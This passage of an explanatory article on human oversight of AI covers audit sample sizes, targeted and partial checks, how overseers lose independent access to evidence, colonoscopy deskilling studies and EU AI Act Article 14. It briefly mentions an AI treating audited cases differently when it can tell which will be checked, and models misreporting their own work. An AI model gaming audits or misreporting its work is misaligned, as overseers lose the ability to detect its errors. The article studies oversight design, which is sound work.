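because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean audits, the bound is about 1%, since an AI that was wrong 1% of the time would get through all 300 without an error only 4.9% of the time. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

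If a hospital produces 50,000 AI summaries a year, an audit of 300 could find no errors even if nearly 500 of the year's summaries, or about 1%, were wrong.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that the auditor catches every error and that the AI stays the same. Checking 300 readings from one night gives little evidence about other nights. If the auditor notices only 60% of errors, the bound rises from 1% to 1.7%. If the developer replaced the model halfway through, only the last 150 audits apply to the new one, and its bound is 2%. The AI must also be unable to tell which cases the auditor will check, because it might handle those differently.

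### Rare and severe errors

Suppose an AI makes a potentially fatal mistake in one summary out of 10,000. An audit of 300 random summaries has only a 3% chance of catching such a summary in its sample. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the hospital would need to audit 30,000 summaries and find no such mistakes. At ten minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours.

The hospital can do much better by auditing where fatal mistakes are likely. Say that patients with kidney failure account for 2% of the summaries but 80% of the fatal mistakes, because many common drugs are dangerous for them. The rate among these patients is then one in 250, and 300 audits of their summaries have a 70% chance of finding at least one mistake. The hospital should not treat the error rate in this small group as the overall rate, since an error rate of 1% among these patients would add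 only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. It should also keep some audits random, because targeted audits won't find a danger that nobody suspected.

The EDPS recommends closer scrutiny of high-risk cases and cases where the system's confidence is low. Risk is a good guide if the auditor can judge it without the AI, for instance from a list of dialysis patients. Confidence is a poorer guide because it comes from the AI. The EDPS adds that sampling finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no correction. An audit can therefore help the hospital decide whether to keep using the AI, but it doesn't protect the next patient from an error.

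### Combining full and partial checks

A full check of a summary might mean reading the whole record, which takes 30 minutes. A partial check might compare only the allergies, medications and kidney results with the record, which takes one minute. In an invented example, a hospital does partial checks on 2,000 random summaries and finds a concern in 100. It then does full checks on a random sample of those 100 and a random sample of the other 1,900.

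| Result of partial check | Share of summaries | Full checks | Errors found | Contribution to overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 5% | 50 | 40 | 5% × 80% = 4.0% |
| No concern | 95% | 200 | 2 | 95% × 1% = 0.95% |

The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, and the work takes 158 hours. To get the same precision from full checks alone, the hospital would need 350 hours to read about 700 records. The partial checks save time because they separate the summaries into two groups with very different error rates.

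The 200 full checks are the only way to learn what the partial check misses, which in this example is about one error in five. A manager may still be tempted to skip them because they found almost nothing.

### How access decays

An overseer can lose independent access gradually, through a series of changes that each look reasonable.

| What changes | Why it seems reasonable | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
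| Raw data disappear from the screen | The AI's version is tidier and nearly always right | Overseers rarely open the original data, or cannot find them when asked |
| Caseloads rise | Most cases go through without trouble | The average time per case falls below the time a check takes |
| The AI takes over the second source | Extra data make the AI more accurate | The source and the AI stop disagreeing |
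| Skill fades | The AI does the difficult part | Overseers do worse than they used to when they work without the AI |

These changes reinforce one another. Overseers with too many cases stop opening the raw data, so nobody objects when a designer removes the button that opens it, and after that nobody gets practice reading the data.

Some of the warning signs have innocent explanations, so they call for a closer look. A source and an AI may stop giving different results because the AI has improved, or because somebody has connected both to the same probe. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed because the tool was good or because they had stopped judging for themselves.

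Inserting known errors helps to tell these apart. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds pictures of fictional threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. It gives the screeners practice as well as testing them.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor steers the camera and sees the raw picture, so they have independent access to the evidence even when AI software marks possible growths on the screen. But that access is of little use if the doctor no longer notices growths the software misses.

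*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the period from about three months before the change with those from the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

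| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points in examinations without AI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

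The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less focused without it. They also think earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, if the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell whether this happened without examining how each trial chose its doctors.

The main finding also faces serious objections. Nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.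 The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline is likely by chance alone. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Some of them did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have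 missed a modest change.

Both results may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is only partly reassuring for oversight, because most overseers, like the Polish doctors, will work with the AI every week and need to notice when it is wrong.

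van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. A hospital would have to combine results from many doctors. With 100 unaided examinations and a detection rate of 28%, one doctor's figure has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so a fall of 6 points could go unnoticed.

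### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

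The Act's provision on automation bias also requires that the overseer be able to stay aware that people may come to trust the output too much or without thinking, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A stricter rule covers systems that use biometric data, such as people's faces, to identify them at a distance. Under Article 14, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

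None of this applies yet, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that update, only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

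### Whether the law secures independent access

Article 14 does not specify where the overseer's evidence must come from. The cold store's AI could come with a manual about its limits, a warning against over-reliance and a stop button, and the supervisor would still see only "Door: closed". The FDA's guidance on independent review has a similar gap. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system whose errors they cannot detect, and a future standard might make this explicit. For now, a buyer who wants a separate source should write it into the contract.

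The two-person rule comes closest to providing an independent source of evidence, but both people may rely on the same evidence. Suppose that 8% of a system's false matches would convince anybody, and that each checker carelessly accepts 2% of the rest. One checker would let through 9.8% of the false matches, and two working separately would let through 8.0%. The second checker catches nearly all the careless errors but none of the convincing false matches, which an identity document or a fingerprint might expose.

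The EDPS paper gives more practical advice than the Act, though it offers no legal interpretation. It recommends allowing enough time for review, holding regular outside audits, and checking whether overseers should judge a case before they see the system's answer. When two people review a decision, they can work in parallel without knowing each other's view. These measures help overseers form their own judgement, but they do not provide evidence that is independent of the system.

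The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes that organisations collect feedback from the people affected by automated decisions, which gives overseers evidence the AI does not control. A loan applicant knows their own income, for example, so they can spot a wrong figure in the system without relying on the AI. However, complaints reveal only some errors. An applicant who got a loan because the AI overstated their income has little reason to report it, and many people don't know that software was involved.

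### When there is no independent source

Sometimes nobody can get a separate source at a reasonable cost, or at all. There are still ways to reduce the harm.

The owner can make some actions reversible. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day instead of refusing it, and a software agent can work on a copy of a database until somebody approves the change. This only helps if somebody discovers the error while the action can still be reversed, and some actions, such as giving a drug, can't be undone.

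Waiting for outcomes works when harm develops slowly. If a doctor and an AI are both unsure about a small shadow on a scan, a second scan a few weeks later may show whether it has grown. But the delay is dangerous if the shadow is an aggressive cancer.

Narrowing an AI's task can remove the need to rely on a fact that nobody can check. For example, if a delivery drone's operator cannot reliably see whether a child is on a lawn, the drone could deliver only to fenced landing pads. The company would lose some customers, but approval would no longer depend on a blurry image.

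A checking system built differently from the AI may catch some of its errors. The checker should use different data and methods, and preferably a different sensor. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the checker generally misses 10% of errors. If they fail independently, the checker will miss an AI error in 0.2% of cases. If the checker shares the blind spot behind half of the AI's errors, that figure rises to 1.1%. The owner has to audit some cases against ground truth to find out which figure is closer.

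If none of this is possible, the owner should stop counting human approval as a safeguard. The EDPS similarly recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. A risk assessment for the cold store would then assume that the supervisor would not catch a false door report. This would also be fairer to the supervisor, who could otherwise be blamed for an error they had no way of seeing. If the risk is unacceptable under that assumption, the owner should not use the system for this task.

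### Whether a better AI would be a better use of the money

Separate sensors, audits and time for checking all cost money that could go into improving the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases. For the same price, the owner can either buy a model that makes half as many errors or give overseers a separate source of evidence. With that source, the overseers correct 60% of the errors but make 0.5% of the correct outputs wrong. The better model removes 100 errors, while the overseers correct 120 and introduce 49, a net reduction of 71. If the owner buys the better model first, the same overseers would remove only about 10 more errors on net.

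AI is also improving relative to human experts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, notes that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading model scores about 94%. The article concludes that people need regular practice without AI so that they can still oversee it, but paying for that practice is hard to justify in a task where people rarely catch anything the AI misses. The EDPS warns that human oversight can become an excuse for using a defective system.

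However, GPQA gives the experts and the model the same questions, so it compares their knowledge and reasoning. A model that scored 100% could still not detect that the cold store's door was open if its only information about the door was the command to close it. If ten of the 200 errors concern a fact that the AI cannot observe, a better model may still make all ten, and those ten may do the most damage.

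The owner also needs ground truth to know whether the new model is better. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one, they would have to audit about 2,300 cases from each model. An owner who relied on the models' own reports could end up paying for a model that only describes its work more convincingly.

Some purchases both inform the AI and give the supervisor independent evidence. For example, if a door switch is connected to the AI and, by a separate wire, to a lamp, both the AI and the supervisor can detect whether the door is open. For routine work where errors do little harm and can be reversed, most of the money should probably go into the AI, with enough left for random audits. At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours. A separate source that somebody consults in every case is worth its higher cost for the few facts where a single false report could kill someone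 or cause other irreversible damage.
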